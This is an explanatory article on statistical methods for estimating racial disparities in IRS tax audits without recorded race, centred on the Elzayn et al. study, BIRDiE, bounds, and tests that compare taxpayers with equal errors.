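Chen, Kallus and colleagues were the first to work out these biases in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). McCartan and colleagues recount that the paper showed the weighted estimator's error depends on whether race and the outcome are related among people with the same name and address. Elzayn and colleagues instead compared people with the same race probability. This makes the covariance much easier to estimate, because few people share both a full name and a neighborhood, while many share a race probability of about 30 percent.

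Chen and colleagues found no consistent direction of error in the threshold method. The same is true in the invented cases above, where the estimate is too low when audits depend only on race and too high when they depend only on names or addresses. The estimate can also change considerably with the cutoff.

Differences between neighborhoods and differences within them can push the estimate in opposite directions, according to the summary of this work by Xin and colleagues. Neighborhoods where nearly everyone is of one race also differ in wealth, so the people whose race is easiest to estimate can have unusual outcomes. Differences between people in the same neighborhood can offset this, for example when a lender favors minority applicants. Studies that compared estimated race with recorded race in mortgage data often found that estimated race exaggerated the gaps, which would fit if differences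 between neighborhoods mattered more.

### Bounds with almost no assumptions

Kallus, Mao and Zhou took a more cautious approach. They calculated every disparity consistent with the race probabilities and the outcomes, without assuming anything about how race and the outcome are related among people with the same names and addresses.

In the invented population, each half contains at least 200 Black people and at least 200 others. The 45 audits could therefore all have fallen on Black taxpayers, or all on others, so the true gap could be anything from −4.5 to +4.5 points.

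Elzayn and colleagues found the same problem in the tax data, where bounds of this kind could not even show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less than others. The IRS audits only about one return in 200, so unless race probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, either group alone has enough taxpayers to account for all the audits.

Assuming that both covariances are positive narrows the range in the invented population to between 1.02 and 2.83. Researchers can test this assumption only if they know the race of at least some people.

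### Using surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues tried to get a single estimate instead of a range. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), uses surnames as an instrument for race. Surnames are related to race, and the method assumes that they have no relationship with the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Under this assumption, white voters named Smith should be as likely to register as Democrats as white voters named Thomas who live in the same area.

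Suppose that in one neighborhood, people with one surname have a 20 percent probability of being Black and an audit rate of 1.4 percent. People with another surname have an 80 percent probability and an audit rate of 3.1 percent. If x is the audit rate for Black residents and y is the rate for everyone else, then:

0.2x + 0.8y = 1.4

0.8x + 0.2y = 3.1

The solution is x = 3.67 and y = 0.83. The linear estimator gave the same rates earlier because the calculation is the same. But BIRDiE compares people who live in the same place, so differences between neighborhoods can't distort the result.

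A real neighborhood has many surnames and only a few racial groups, which gives far more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible results, such as a negative audit rate. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100 percent. For large datasets, it works in repeated steps:

1. It starts with the BISG probabilities and an initial estimate of the outcome rate for each race.
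2. It updates each person's race probability using their outcome. If Black taxpayers have a higher audit rate, for example, the probability that an audited person is Black goes up.
3. It uses the updated probabilities to recalculate the outcome rates, then repeats the process until the numbers settle.

The updated probabilities correct the error in the weighted estimator. In the invented population, an audited person with an original probability of 0.2 should have an updated probability of 0.43, because 6 of the 14 audited people with that original probability are Black.

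McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race and party registration they knew. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered as Democrats. The weighted estimator estimated this gap at 24.1 points, the threshold method at 32.5, and the best BIRDiE model at 48.5. On a measure covering all parties and racial groups, BIRDiE reduced error by up to 84 percent.

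More precise addresses barely improved any of the estimates. BIRDiE did much better for Black and white voters, who made up most of the sample. For Hispanic, Asian and Native voters, all the methods did about equally well.

The method's accuracy depends on surnames being unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption fails if someone uses surnames to make decisions, such as a political campaign choosing which voters to contact. It can also fail if surnames indicate ancestry within a broad racial category. An Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian American, so an outcome that depends on income would differ by surname even among Asian Americans in the same place. Tax audits could have this problem, since income and family structure affect who claims the EITC.

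McCartan and colleagues recommend sorting surnames into groups by likely origin and checking whether the results change. In the North Carolina test, party registration differed slightly between the nine groups they used. Voters with long-established American surnames such as Smith and Brown were somewhat more likely to register as Republicans than other voters of the same race in the same place. Accounting for the groups changed the estimated registration rates by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.6 points. First names are riskier to use this way because parents' choice of name can reflect income and education.

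The researchers also applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns from 2019 to study the mortgage interest deduction. They estimated that 10.6 percent of white filers claimed it, compared with 6.5 percent of Black filers and 4.6 percent of Hispanic filers. Lower rates of having a mortgage could explain the difference for Black filers.

### Good predictions can give poor estimates

Better predictions of individual race don't always give better estimates of disparities. Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, then assigned each voter their most likely race based on name and address. These labels were correct for 81 percent of voters.

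Black voters' average monthly premium was $2.66 higher than white voters' using reported race and $3.42 higher using the assigned labels. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the labels made the gaps smaller. The Asian gap, for example, fell from $2.04 to $1.77.

The first of two effects was that mislabeling people blurs the differences between groups. To isolate it, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their reported race and then compared the labeled groups. The Black gap fell to $1.71 because the group labeled Black included many white voters. They also proved that mislabeling always reduces the overall variation between groups if it is balanced, meaning that for every pair of groups, about as many people are mislabeled in one direction as in the other.

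Second, the labeling errors followed a geographic pattern. They were larger in ZIP codes whose racial makeup differed most from the state's, and they were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment, which can push the estimate up. Premiums in the test depended only on ZIP code, age and gender, much like the invented case in which audits depended only on names or addresses and the threshold method exaggerated the gap. After adjusting for age, gender and local conditions, the estimated Black gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

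The weighted estimator also has a mixed record. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.3 million adult patients at American primary care practices. About 73 percent of the patients had their race recorded late, so the researchers could estimate health gaps while race was missing and check the results once it was recorded.

They tried using BIFSG probabilities to make up for the missing records. The probabilities predicted individual race fairly well, especially for Hispanic patients, but less well for Native American patients. Using the probabilities brought the estimated rates for all six health outcomes closer to the true rates. But it significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three outcomes: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and a blood sugar test. It did not for high blood pressure, depression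 or depression screening. BIFSG often overestimated the rates for minority groups but never for white patients. The gap between two groups can be wrong even when both rates have improved, because errors cancel only if they go in the same direction.

The linear estimator has done better, but in tests that partly favored it. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, tested estimators on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area. The applications recorded race but not names, so the researchers gave each applicant a random surname typical of their race. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9 percent of the rate for white applicants. The weighted estimator was off by 10.6 percentage points on average and understated the gap. A regression on the race probabilities, which extends the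 linear estimator to several groups, was off by 2.2 points.

Part of the improvement came from a better estimate of who applies for mortgages. Hispanic people made up 45 percent of the area's population but only 17 percent of the applicants. Adjusting the racial makeup in the formula to match the applicants' incomes lowered the Hispanic share to 26 percent. The random surnames also guaranteed that surnames affected approval only through race, as the regression requires, whereas real surnames may affect it in other ways.

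In a separate simulation by Fisher and colleagues, living in one area directly raised or lowered a person's chance of approval. When this effect reached about 30 percentage points, the regression became less accurate than the weighted and threshold methods. They suggest estimating race from surnames alone, which avoids the problem but gives less precise results.

Similar errors affect measures other than audit rates, such as the share of incorrect returns that a selection rule misses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) extends the work of Chen and colleagues to these measures. Suppose a rule misses 500 of 1,000 incorrect returns and catches the other 500. The probabilities that the taxpayer is Black add up to 90 in each group, so the rule seems to miss 50 percent of the incorrect returns from Black taxpayers. If those probabilities are on average 4 points too low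 among the missed returns but correct among the caught ones, 110 of the missed returns and 90 of the caught ones came from Black taxpayers, and the true share missed is 55 percent. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend recalculating the result for a range of plausible errors in the probabilities and reporting the full range of results.

### Uncertainty in the race probabilities

An ordinary standard error for the disparity reflects only the randomness in whom the agency audited, not the error in the race probabilities. The racial makeup of a block group is estimated from a survey that reaches only some of its residents. If the survey happens to include too few Black residents, everyone in the block group gets too low a probability of being Black. Neighbors share this error, so it doesn't average out among them, and the ordinary standard error is too small.

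In the invented population, the race probabilities of the two halves differed by 0.6, which gave a linear estimate of 2.83 points. If the true difference were 0.55 because of survey error, the estimate would be 3.09 points. If it were 0.65, the estimate would be 2.62 points.

Lu and colleagues address this in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024). They use a version of the bootstrap, a technique that measures uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many randomly redrawn versions of the data. An ordinary bootstrap redraws only the people being studied. The dual bootstrap also redraws the race data:

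1. For each area, it draws a new racial makeup at random, from a range based on the survey's estimate and margin of error. It can also redraw the surname table.
2. It redraws the people in the study at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. It recalculates everyone's race probability and the disparity.
4. It repeats these steps many times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.

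In simulations by Lu and colleagues, redrawing the race data usually made little difference, which led them to conclude that bias was probably a larger source of error than random variation. Elzayn and colleagues found that the dual bootstrap made their estimates only slightly less precise. A larger dataset reduces random variation but not the bias. If the invented population had 2 million people in the same proportions, the weighted estimate would still be 1.02 points and the linear estimate 2.83.

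## The racial gap in IRS audit rates

In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity. According to Stanford University's institute for artificial intelligence (Stanford HAI 2023), Treasury economists began working with RegLab, a Stanford research group, to apply the order to tax audits. Elzayn and colleagues released the first version of their study in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in February 2025. The eight researchers came from the Treasury, the IRS and several universities.

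Tax records are confidential, so Treasury economists carried out every step that required taxpayers' names and gave the other researchers anonymous data. The IRS explained its selection methods to some of the team, but its rules barred them from publishing details that could help taxpayers avoid an audit.

The main analysis covers 148.3 million individual returns for tax year 2014. The IRS selected 780,627 of them, or 0.53 percent, for operational audits. The team chose 2014 because it was the most recent year for which the IRS had finished nearly all its audits.

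### The overall gap

The IRS audited 0.39 percent of taxpayers whose estimated probability of being Black was below 5 percent and 1.99 percent of those whose probability was above 95 percent. Across the 5-point bands in between, the audit rate never fell as the probability increased.

The team used the weighted and linear estimators to turn this pattern into audit rates for Black taxpayers and everyone else. The results, in percent, were:

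| Taxpayers | Black, weighted | Others, weighted | Black, linear | Others, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 0.36 |
| EITC claimants | 2.99 | 1.04 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| Everyone else | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Across all taxpayers, the weighted estimator gives a gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers of 0.81 percentage points, and the linear estimator gives 1.34. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They filed about 12 percent of returns but, at these rates, received 29 to 40 percent of the audits.

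There are so many returns that chance variation in whom the IRS audited adds little uncertainty to the estimates. The ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the weighted estimate is only 0.81 to 0.82 points. But Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, warn that such intervals can create false confidence. When Elzayn and colleagues used the dual bootstrap to include the error in the race probabilities, the intervals widened to 0.73–0.91 points for the weighted estimate and 1.17–1.46 points for the linear one, both still far from zero.

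The team also checked whether its assumptions could support a narrower range. It used a computer program to find the smallest and largest gaps that could result from different ways of dividing the audits between Black and other taxpayers. Each division had to match the audit rate at every level of race probability and keep both average covariances from being negative. The smallest gap was 0.81 points and the largest was 1.35, almost exactly the two estimates. Narrowing the range would therefore take more data or stronger assumptions.

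### How much of the gap comes from the EITC

Before the study, the leading explanation for the gap was that Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the EITC and that the IRS audited EITC claimants more often. Both parts are true. By the weighted estimates, 32.4 percent of Black taxpayers claimed the credit, compared with 17.3 percent of others. The IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants and 0.31 percent of everyone else.

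This isn't the whole explanation, because audit rates also differed between Black and non-Black claimants. The gap among claimants was 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points, larger than in the whole population. Among people who didn't claim the credit, it was 0.10 to 0.18 points.

The team split the overall gap into three parts. Let c be the share of a group that claims the EITC, p the audit rate of claimants and q the audit rate of non-claimants. The subscripts B and N stand for Black and non-Black taxpayers, and a letter without a subscript refers to everyone. The parts are:

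- different audit rates among claimants: (p_B − p)c_B − (p_N − p)c_N
- different audit rates among non-claimants: (q_B − q)(1 − c_B) − (q_N − q)(1 − c_N)
- different rates of claiming: (c_B − c_N)(p − q)

With the weighted estimates, the total gap is 0.81 percentage points. Different audit rates among claimants account for 0.57 points, calculated as (2.99 − 1.44) × 0.324 − (1.04 − 1.44) × 0.173. Different rates of claiming account for 0.17 points, and the remaining 0.07 arises among non-claimants. Depending on the estimator, different audit rates among claimants account for 70 to 73 percent of the gap and different rates of claiming for 20 to 21 percent.

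These shares depend on the formula used to calculate them. Black taxpayers are more likely to be claimants, and Black claimants are audited at a higher rate than other claimants. Part of the gap exists only because both differences occur together, and the formula has to assign that part to one or the other.

The gap among claimants contributes (2.99 − 1.04) × 0.324 = 0.63 points, or 78 percent of the total, if the calculation uses Black taxpayers' claiming rate. It contributes 1.95 × 0.173 = 0.34 points, or 41 percent, if the calculation uses the claiming rate of other taxpayers. The linear estimates give a wider range, from 32 to 83 percent.

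The choice of formula can explain why summaries of the study give different figures. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* attributes nearly 80 percent of the gap to different audit rates among claimants, close to the result from the formula that uses Black taxpayers' claiming rate. Even with the lowest figure, EITC claiming leaves about a third of the gap unexplained.

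### Where the gap is largest

Mail audits account for 0.80 of the 0.81 percentage points in the weighted estimate of the gap, and field and office audits together account for 0.01. About 70 percent of the gap comes from audits that began before the IRS paid the refund.

A taxpayer spends about 30 hours on a mail audit, according to research the team cites. If mail audits take Black and non-Black taxpayers equally long, Black taxpayers spend an extra 0.24 to 0.40 hours per return because of the gap, on average, including those the IRS didn't audit. For comparison, the average taxpayer spends 0.16 hours on audits of all kinds.

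Among EITC claimants, the Dependent Database (DDb) produced 78.5 percent of the gap, but it also selected 74 percent of the audits. The IRS's other selection methods produced a gap too, of 0.42 to 0.62 percentage points, so changing the DDb alone would leave some of the disparity.

The gap also varies with family situation. Stanford HAI gave these weighted estimates from the 2023 version of the study for unmarried men who claimed the EITC:

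| Unmarried men claiming the EITC | Black | Others | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dependents | 7.73% | 3.46% | 4.27 points | 2.2 |
| Without dependents | 5.66% | 2.00% | 3.66 points | 2.8 |

The racial gap in audit rates was larger in percentage points for men with dependents, but larger as a ratio for men without them. The percentage-point gap was smaller for unmarried women and for couples filing jointly. A Black unmarried man with dependents was nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black married claimant who filed jointly. That comparison does not isolate the effect of race, because the two groups also differ in sex, marriage and dependents.

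The racial gap in audit rates was smaller among claimants with more than $25,000 in business receipts. The weighted estimates for this group were 1.58 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.89 percent for others, compared with 3.02 and 1.04 percent among all other claimants. Claimants with substantial business income are more expensive to audit, and the IRS audited them less often overall, even though they tend to owe more when an audit finds an error.

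Black taxpayers had higher estimated audit rates than other taxpayers at all income levels, and the gap appeared largest at incomes that could qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The researchers consider disparate treatment unlikely among EITC claimants, because software selects most of them for audit without using race. They could not rule it out among higher-income taxpayers, whose selection may involve more human judgment.

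### Comparing the estimates with reported race

The bounds depend on the race probabilities being calibrated and on neither covariance being negative. To test these conditions, the team needed taxpayers whose race it knew. North Carolina required voters to report their race at registration until 1993, then made the question optional.

The team used the state's voter file from the end of 2020. Treasury staff, working separately from the main analysis, first matched voters to taxpayers who had the same ZIP code, first name, last name and full street address. They then matched the remaining records more loosely, for example by ZIP code, street address and only the first letters of the names. This linked about 2.5 million records, or 47 percent of the state's taxpayers. The researchers left out all information about voting and political party.

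The race probabilities were roughly calibrated and also ranked people well. In a random pair of one Black and one non-Black taxpayer from the matched records, the Black taxpayer would have the higher estimated probability of being Black about 90 percent of the time.

To check the first covariance, the team sorted about 1.6 million of the matched taxpayers into 100 groups by race probability. Within these groups, taxpayers who had reported being Black generally had a higher audit rate than the others, so the weighted estimate is too low. To check the second, the team looked at Black and non-Black taxpayers separately. The audit rate rose with race probability among both, so the linear estimate is too high. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant at the 1 percent level, for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants.

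The match also let the team calculate the gap directly from reported race. For the North Carolina taxpayers, after recalibration, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Taxpayers | Weighted | Reported race | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| EITC claimants | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This is the covariance test in another form, but it also establishes that the disparity exists when researchers use reported race.

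The matched taxpayers differ from the country as a whole, so the team recalculated the gap by reported race, giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of taxpayers. The gap rose to 1.28 points overall and 2.39 points among EITC claimants, both within the national bounds. The overall figure is near the upper bound, so the true national gap may be closer to 1.34 points than to 0.81 if the reweighted sample represents the country well.

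The team also matched 2023 voter files from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. The covariances were similar to those in North Carolina. Match rates were lower, from 23 percent in Tennessee to 39 percent in Louisiana, as expected, since the voter records are nine years newer than the tax returns.

### Where the upper limit fails

For taxpayers who didn't claim the EITC, the second covariance was about zero in the North Carolina data and slightly negative after reweighting, so the linear estimate may be too low to serve as an upper limit. The gap by reported race for this group was 0.20 percentage points in North Carolina, or 0.27 after reweighting, both above the national linear estimate of 0.18.

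The true gap may also exceed the upper limit for high earners and for married couples who file jointly and claim the EITC. The weighted estimate is more dependable as a lower limit for these groups. The possible error in the upper limit has little effect on the overall result, because the gap among non-claimants is small and both covariances were positive for the population as a whole.

### Other ways of estimating race and other years

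To find out how much the result depended on BIFSG, the team estimated race in several other ways. The overall gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Weighted | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Only returns with first name, surname and location data | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Adding income and marital status | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Recalibrated with North Carolina records | 0.77 | 1.62 |
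| Recalibrated with reweighted North Carolina records | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Location only | 0.70 | 1.74 |

The estimates ranged from 0.70 to 1.74 points. Using location alone gives the widest range because it separates Black and non-Black taxpayers less well than using names and location together, but the gap is still large.

The weighted estimates for tax years 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were comparable to those for 2014, both for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants.

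### A separate study with recorded race

Other economists have linked national tax data to records of race. Elzayn and colleagues report that a 2024 working paper by Elena Derby, Connor Dowd and Jacob Mortenson confirmed the audit gap among residents of certain tax-subsidized apartments across the country. This evidence doesn't depend on names or on who registers to vote. But residents of subsidized housing are not typical taxpayers, so the result is better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

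Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, tested BIFSG using tax data linked to recorded race and ethnicity. They found that it gives non-white people too high a probability of being white, so it understates the difference in the EITC between white and non-white taxpayers.

The finding can't directly correct the audit estimates because it concerns the EITC rather than audits, and it compares white people, not Black people, with everyone else. But if BIFSG makes a similar error for Black taxpayers, they may claim the EITC more often than the weighted estimates indicate. Differences in claiming could then explain more of the audit gap than the 21 percent in the weighted calculation. The linear estimates already allow for a larger difference, with 41 percent of Black taxpayers and 16 percent of others claiming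 the credit.

### Objections to the study

The legal news site Above the Law published the criticism that the researchers had no definite data on race and relied on assumptions. This is true of the national estimates, but the team tested the assumptions on people who had reported their race and found a gap in those records too. The working paper on apartment residents supports the same conclusion. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, also confirmed the initial findings, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

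A stronger objection is that voters who match tax records differ from other taxpayers. The match missed 53 percent of North Carolina's taxpayers, probably including many who had moved, since it relied on addresses. EITC claimants who move often may also have more trouble proving where a child lived. Reweighting can adjust for information on a tax return, such as whether someone claims dependents, but not for how often a person moves. Similar results in six other states don't resolve the objection, because they came from the same kind of match. The estimates that use location alone don't use voter records to calculate the gap, but voter records are still needed to justify treating the two estimates as bounds.

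The study's estimates also end in 2018, before the IRS replaced the DDb's scoring model in 2024. In September 2024, the Treasury's advisory committee on racial equity (TACRE) was still relying on the 2014 results in its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee*. The results were similar from 2010 to 2018, which suggests that the gap was not limited to one year, but they can't show how large it is under the new model.

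The study only compares Black taxpayers with everyone else, a group that combines white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American taxpayers, whose audit rates may differ. If the IRS also audits some of these groups more often than white taxpayers, the gap between Black and white taxpayers is larger than the one in the study. Elzayn and colleagues leave these groups to future research and note that the 2024 working paper contains some evidence about them.

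## Comparing taxpayers with the same errors

The most common objection to the IRS results is that Black taxpayers may face more audits because their returns contain more errors. Audits exist to find errors, so a system that works well should audit a group more often if its members make more or larger mistakes. The argument has three premises:

1. Black taxpayers make more errors, or larger ones, than other taxpayers.
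2. The IRS is more likely to audit a return with a larger error.
3. The IRS is equally likely to audit a Black and a non-Black taxpayer whose errors are the same size.

If all three are true, differences in errors explain the whole gap in audit rates. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same errors, the gap must also have another cause.

To test any of these premises, researchers need to know the errors of people the IRS never audited. They can't compare the errors of two groups without knowing the errors of everyone in both. To calculate the audit rate among people with a $3,000 error, they also have to count those the IRS didn't audit.

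### Errors that nobody checked

An agency usually learns whether a return is wrong only by auditing it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the true answer, or "label", is usually known only for the cases that were checked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date.

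In an invented example, an agency audits 31 of the 1,000 claimants in Group A and finds errors in 24 of their claims. It audits 17 of the 1,000 claimants in Group B and finds errors in 8. The table shows two situations that would both produce these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **If Group A makes more errors** | | |
| Claims with errors | 300 | 100 |
| Share of them audited | 8% | 8% |
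| **If both groups make the same number** | | |
| Claims with errors | 200 | 200 |
| Share of them audited | 12% | 4% |

If Group A makes more errors, the objection is correct. If both groups make the same number of errors, people with errors in Group A are three times as likely to be audited as people with errors in Group B. The agency's files would look the same in both cases. Another year of audits chosen by the same rule would not show which case is true, because the agency would again check the kinds of claims it already suspects.

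Statisticians can sometimes correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it includes too rarely. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to recover the missing information. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection. An examiner who acts on something that isn't in the records can violate the first condition. Software that selects only the top-ranked returns leaves some kinds with almost no chance of an audit, and weighting can't make up for returns that nobody checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything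 the decision maker saw.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated audit programs using IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014, where the true errors were known. Programs that always picked the returns with the largest predicted errors gave badly biased estimates of the average error among all taxpayers. Picking even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. The IRS does not use operational audits to estimate how much income tax individuals fail to report.

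### Using research audits to fill in the missing errors

Research audits avoid the selective labels problem because the IRS draws the returns at random. Elzayn and colleagues used the EITC returns from the nearly 72,000 research audits of 2010 to 2014 to estimate the size of Black and non-Black claimants' errors. They measured errors as underreporting, which is the tax owed minus the tax reported and so includes credits claimed by mistake.

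They then used Bayes' rule to calculate an audit rate for each size of error:

rate(j,k) = audited(j,k) × rate(j) / all(j,k)

Here j is the group, either Black or non-Black, and k is a range of error sizes. The left side, rate(j,k), is the audit rate among members of the group with errors of that size. The terms on the right are:

- audited(j,k), the share of the group's audited returns that have errors of that size, which comes from operational audits;
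- rate(j), the group's overall audit rate, which the team had already estimated;
- all(j,k), the share of all the group's returns that have errors of that size, which comes from research audits.

The team used the race probabilities to estimate each term.

In the invented example, suppose random audits show that 20 percent of claims in each group have errors. In Group A, 3.1 percent of claims were audited, and 24 of the 31 audited claims had errors. The audit rate among claims with errors is therefore 24/31 × 3.1/20, or 12 percent. The same calculation for Group B is 8/17 × 1.7/20, or 4 percent. The random audits show which of the two situations is real.

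### The result for EITC claimants

Elzayn and colleagues sorted EITC claimants into 11 bins by underreporting, one for returns with none and ten equal groups for returns with some. Black claimants' errors were concentrated in the bins with more underreporting. But within every bin, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants than for others, and in many bins the difference was large. Differences in the size of errors therefore can't explain the whole gap in audit rates.

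The DDb looks for overclaimed refundable credits, so total underreporting may be the wrong measure. When the team instead compared claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts of these credits, Black claimants still had higher audit rates, both for all audits and for DDb audits alone.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Operational audits usually examine only a few items, so they can miss errors. If the IRS finds only $1,000 of a $4,000 error, the return is grouped with returns that have smaller errors. This affects the racial comparison only if audits miss more for one group than for the other. The team notes that operational audits tend to examine the items where the IRS suspects a problem, which limits how much they miss.

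Research audits miss some errors too, and the IRS adjusts its own estimates of unpaid tax to allow for this. The known inaccuracies are mostly among people with very high incomes, so the team did not expect them to matter much for EITC claimants.

When a taxpayer doesn't reply to an audit, the audit counts as having found an error even if the claim was correct. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Some Black claimants who made no error could therefore end up in the higher bins, making the racial gap look too large there and too small among returns without errors.

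The estimates for each bin are also less certain than the estimate of the overall gap. Few claimants were in both the research audits and the North Carolina voter records, so the team could not recalibrate the race probabilities for each bin. Because the formula combines three estimates, the true gap may not lie between the weighted and linear results. The weighted results, which the team emphasized, generally showed smaller gaps within bins than the linear ones.

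### Three questions about the gap

People who disagree about whether the audit gap is "real" are often asking different questions:

| Question | Comparison | Answer for EITC claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a raw gap? | All Black claimants and all other claimants | Yes, 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points |
| Is there a gap at equal error? | Claimants with errors of similar size | Yes, in every bin |
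| Is there a gap at equal evidence? | Claimants whose information looks the same to the IRS | Unlikely, because software that doesn't use race selects most of the returns |

The raw gap shows who bears the burden of audits, whatever the reason. It matters most to people concerned with that burden, such as taxpayers waiting for refunds and members of Congress who oversee the IRS.

The racial gap in audit rates among people with the same errors matters to taxpayers who expect the same mistake to carry the same audit risk. It also matters to an agency that defends its audit rates by pointing to differences in compliance.

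The racial gap in audit rates among taxpayers with equal evidence of error is relevant to investigating whether staff or software treated people differently because of race, but it can't show whether a selection rule is a good one. As Elzayn and colleagues point out, if software ignores race, a statistical model that accounts for all of the software's inputs would show no separate effect of race, even if those inputs predicted error poorly and mostly affected Black taxpayers.

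Evidence can be less reliable for one group than for another. The DDb uses a measure of the risk that a taxpayer has claimed an ineligible child. The team compared it with the results of research audits:

| EITC claimants with dependents | Black | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Not high-risk in the research audit, but flagged by the DDb | 5% | 3% |
| High-risk in the research audit, but not flagged by the DDb | 76% | 84% |

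The DDb was more likely to wrongly flag Black claimants than other claimants, and less likely to miss problems on Black claimants' returns. Both differences raise their relative audit rate.

Birth records may be one reason for the disparity. The father's Social Security number was missing for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns and 37 percent of others', while the mother's was missing for about 15 percent of both groups' returns. The IRS therefore has a harder time confirming a Black father's relationship to his child. The team could not publish how much weight the DDb gives these records.

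The team also considered whether Black claimants' returns more often contain nearly conclusive evidence of an error, such as a child whom two taxpayers have claimed. Leaving out audits that began because of duplicate claims reduced the weighted gap among EITC claimants only from 1.95 to 1.89 percentage points. The team then built 40 simple models, each using one piece of information that the IRS has. No single piece of information both predicted errors unusually well and produced an unusually large racial gap.

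### Which differences to adjust for

Researchers can also compare taxpayers who are alike in some respects but not all. Elzayn and colleagues did this for EITC claimants, with these results in percentage points:

| Adjusted for | Weighted gap | Linear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Income and whether the taxpayer reported business income | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| Marital status, sex and number of dependents | 1.64 | 2.41 |
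| Whether the taxpayer used a paid preparer | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| All of these | 1.42 | 2.09 |

Together, these characteristics account for about 28 percent of the gap. Whether it is fair to subtract that part depends on why the characteristics affect audits.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways that tests for discrimination can mislead. Omitted-variable bias occurs when researchers leave out a relevant factor. If a bank considers payment history but the researchers have no data on it, they may mistake its effects for discrimination. Included-variable bias occurs when researchers adjust for a factor that shouldn't have affected the decision, which can hide the unfairness they are looking for.

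The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated included-variable bias with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for certain jobs, which excluded many Black workers, although the diploma had little to do with job performance. A study that compared only workers with the same education could have hidden the disparity that the diploma rule caused.

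Marital status raises the same issue in tax audits. If unmarried claimants don't make more errors than married ones, adjusting for marital status hides a fault in the audit rule.

Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for risk. They use all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to have done what the decision maker is looking for, then compare how often people of different races with the same risk are selected. A characteristic such as marital status counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same risk of carrying one. The disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard analysis that adjusted for every recorded characteristic.

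Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination* that researchers must always state what they mean by "equally qualified". When they asked hiring managers to rate resumes, Black and white applicants with the same work experience got similar ratings. But when the Black applicants' experience reflected discrimination by earlier employers, their ratings were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A study that adjusted for experience would have missed almost all of this difference.

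For tax audits, the closest equivalent to job performance is the taxpayer's error, since that is what an audit is supposed to find. This is a good reason to compare taxpayers with equal errors rather than adjust for family type or income. But the IRS doesn't know the true error when it selects a return, so no selection rule could fully meet the standard this comparison sets.

### Comparing how often audits find errors

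The outcome test compares how often decisions about each group succeed, such as the share of each group's audits that find an error. It seems to avoid the need for research audits. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending, and it later became popular in studies of policing. Britain's benefits department has also compared outcomes. If audits of Black taxpayers found errors less often than audits of others, the test would suggest that the IRS audits Black taxpayers on weaker suspicion.

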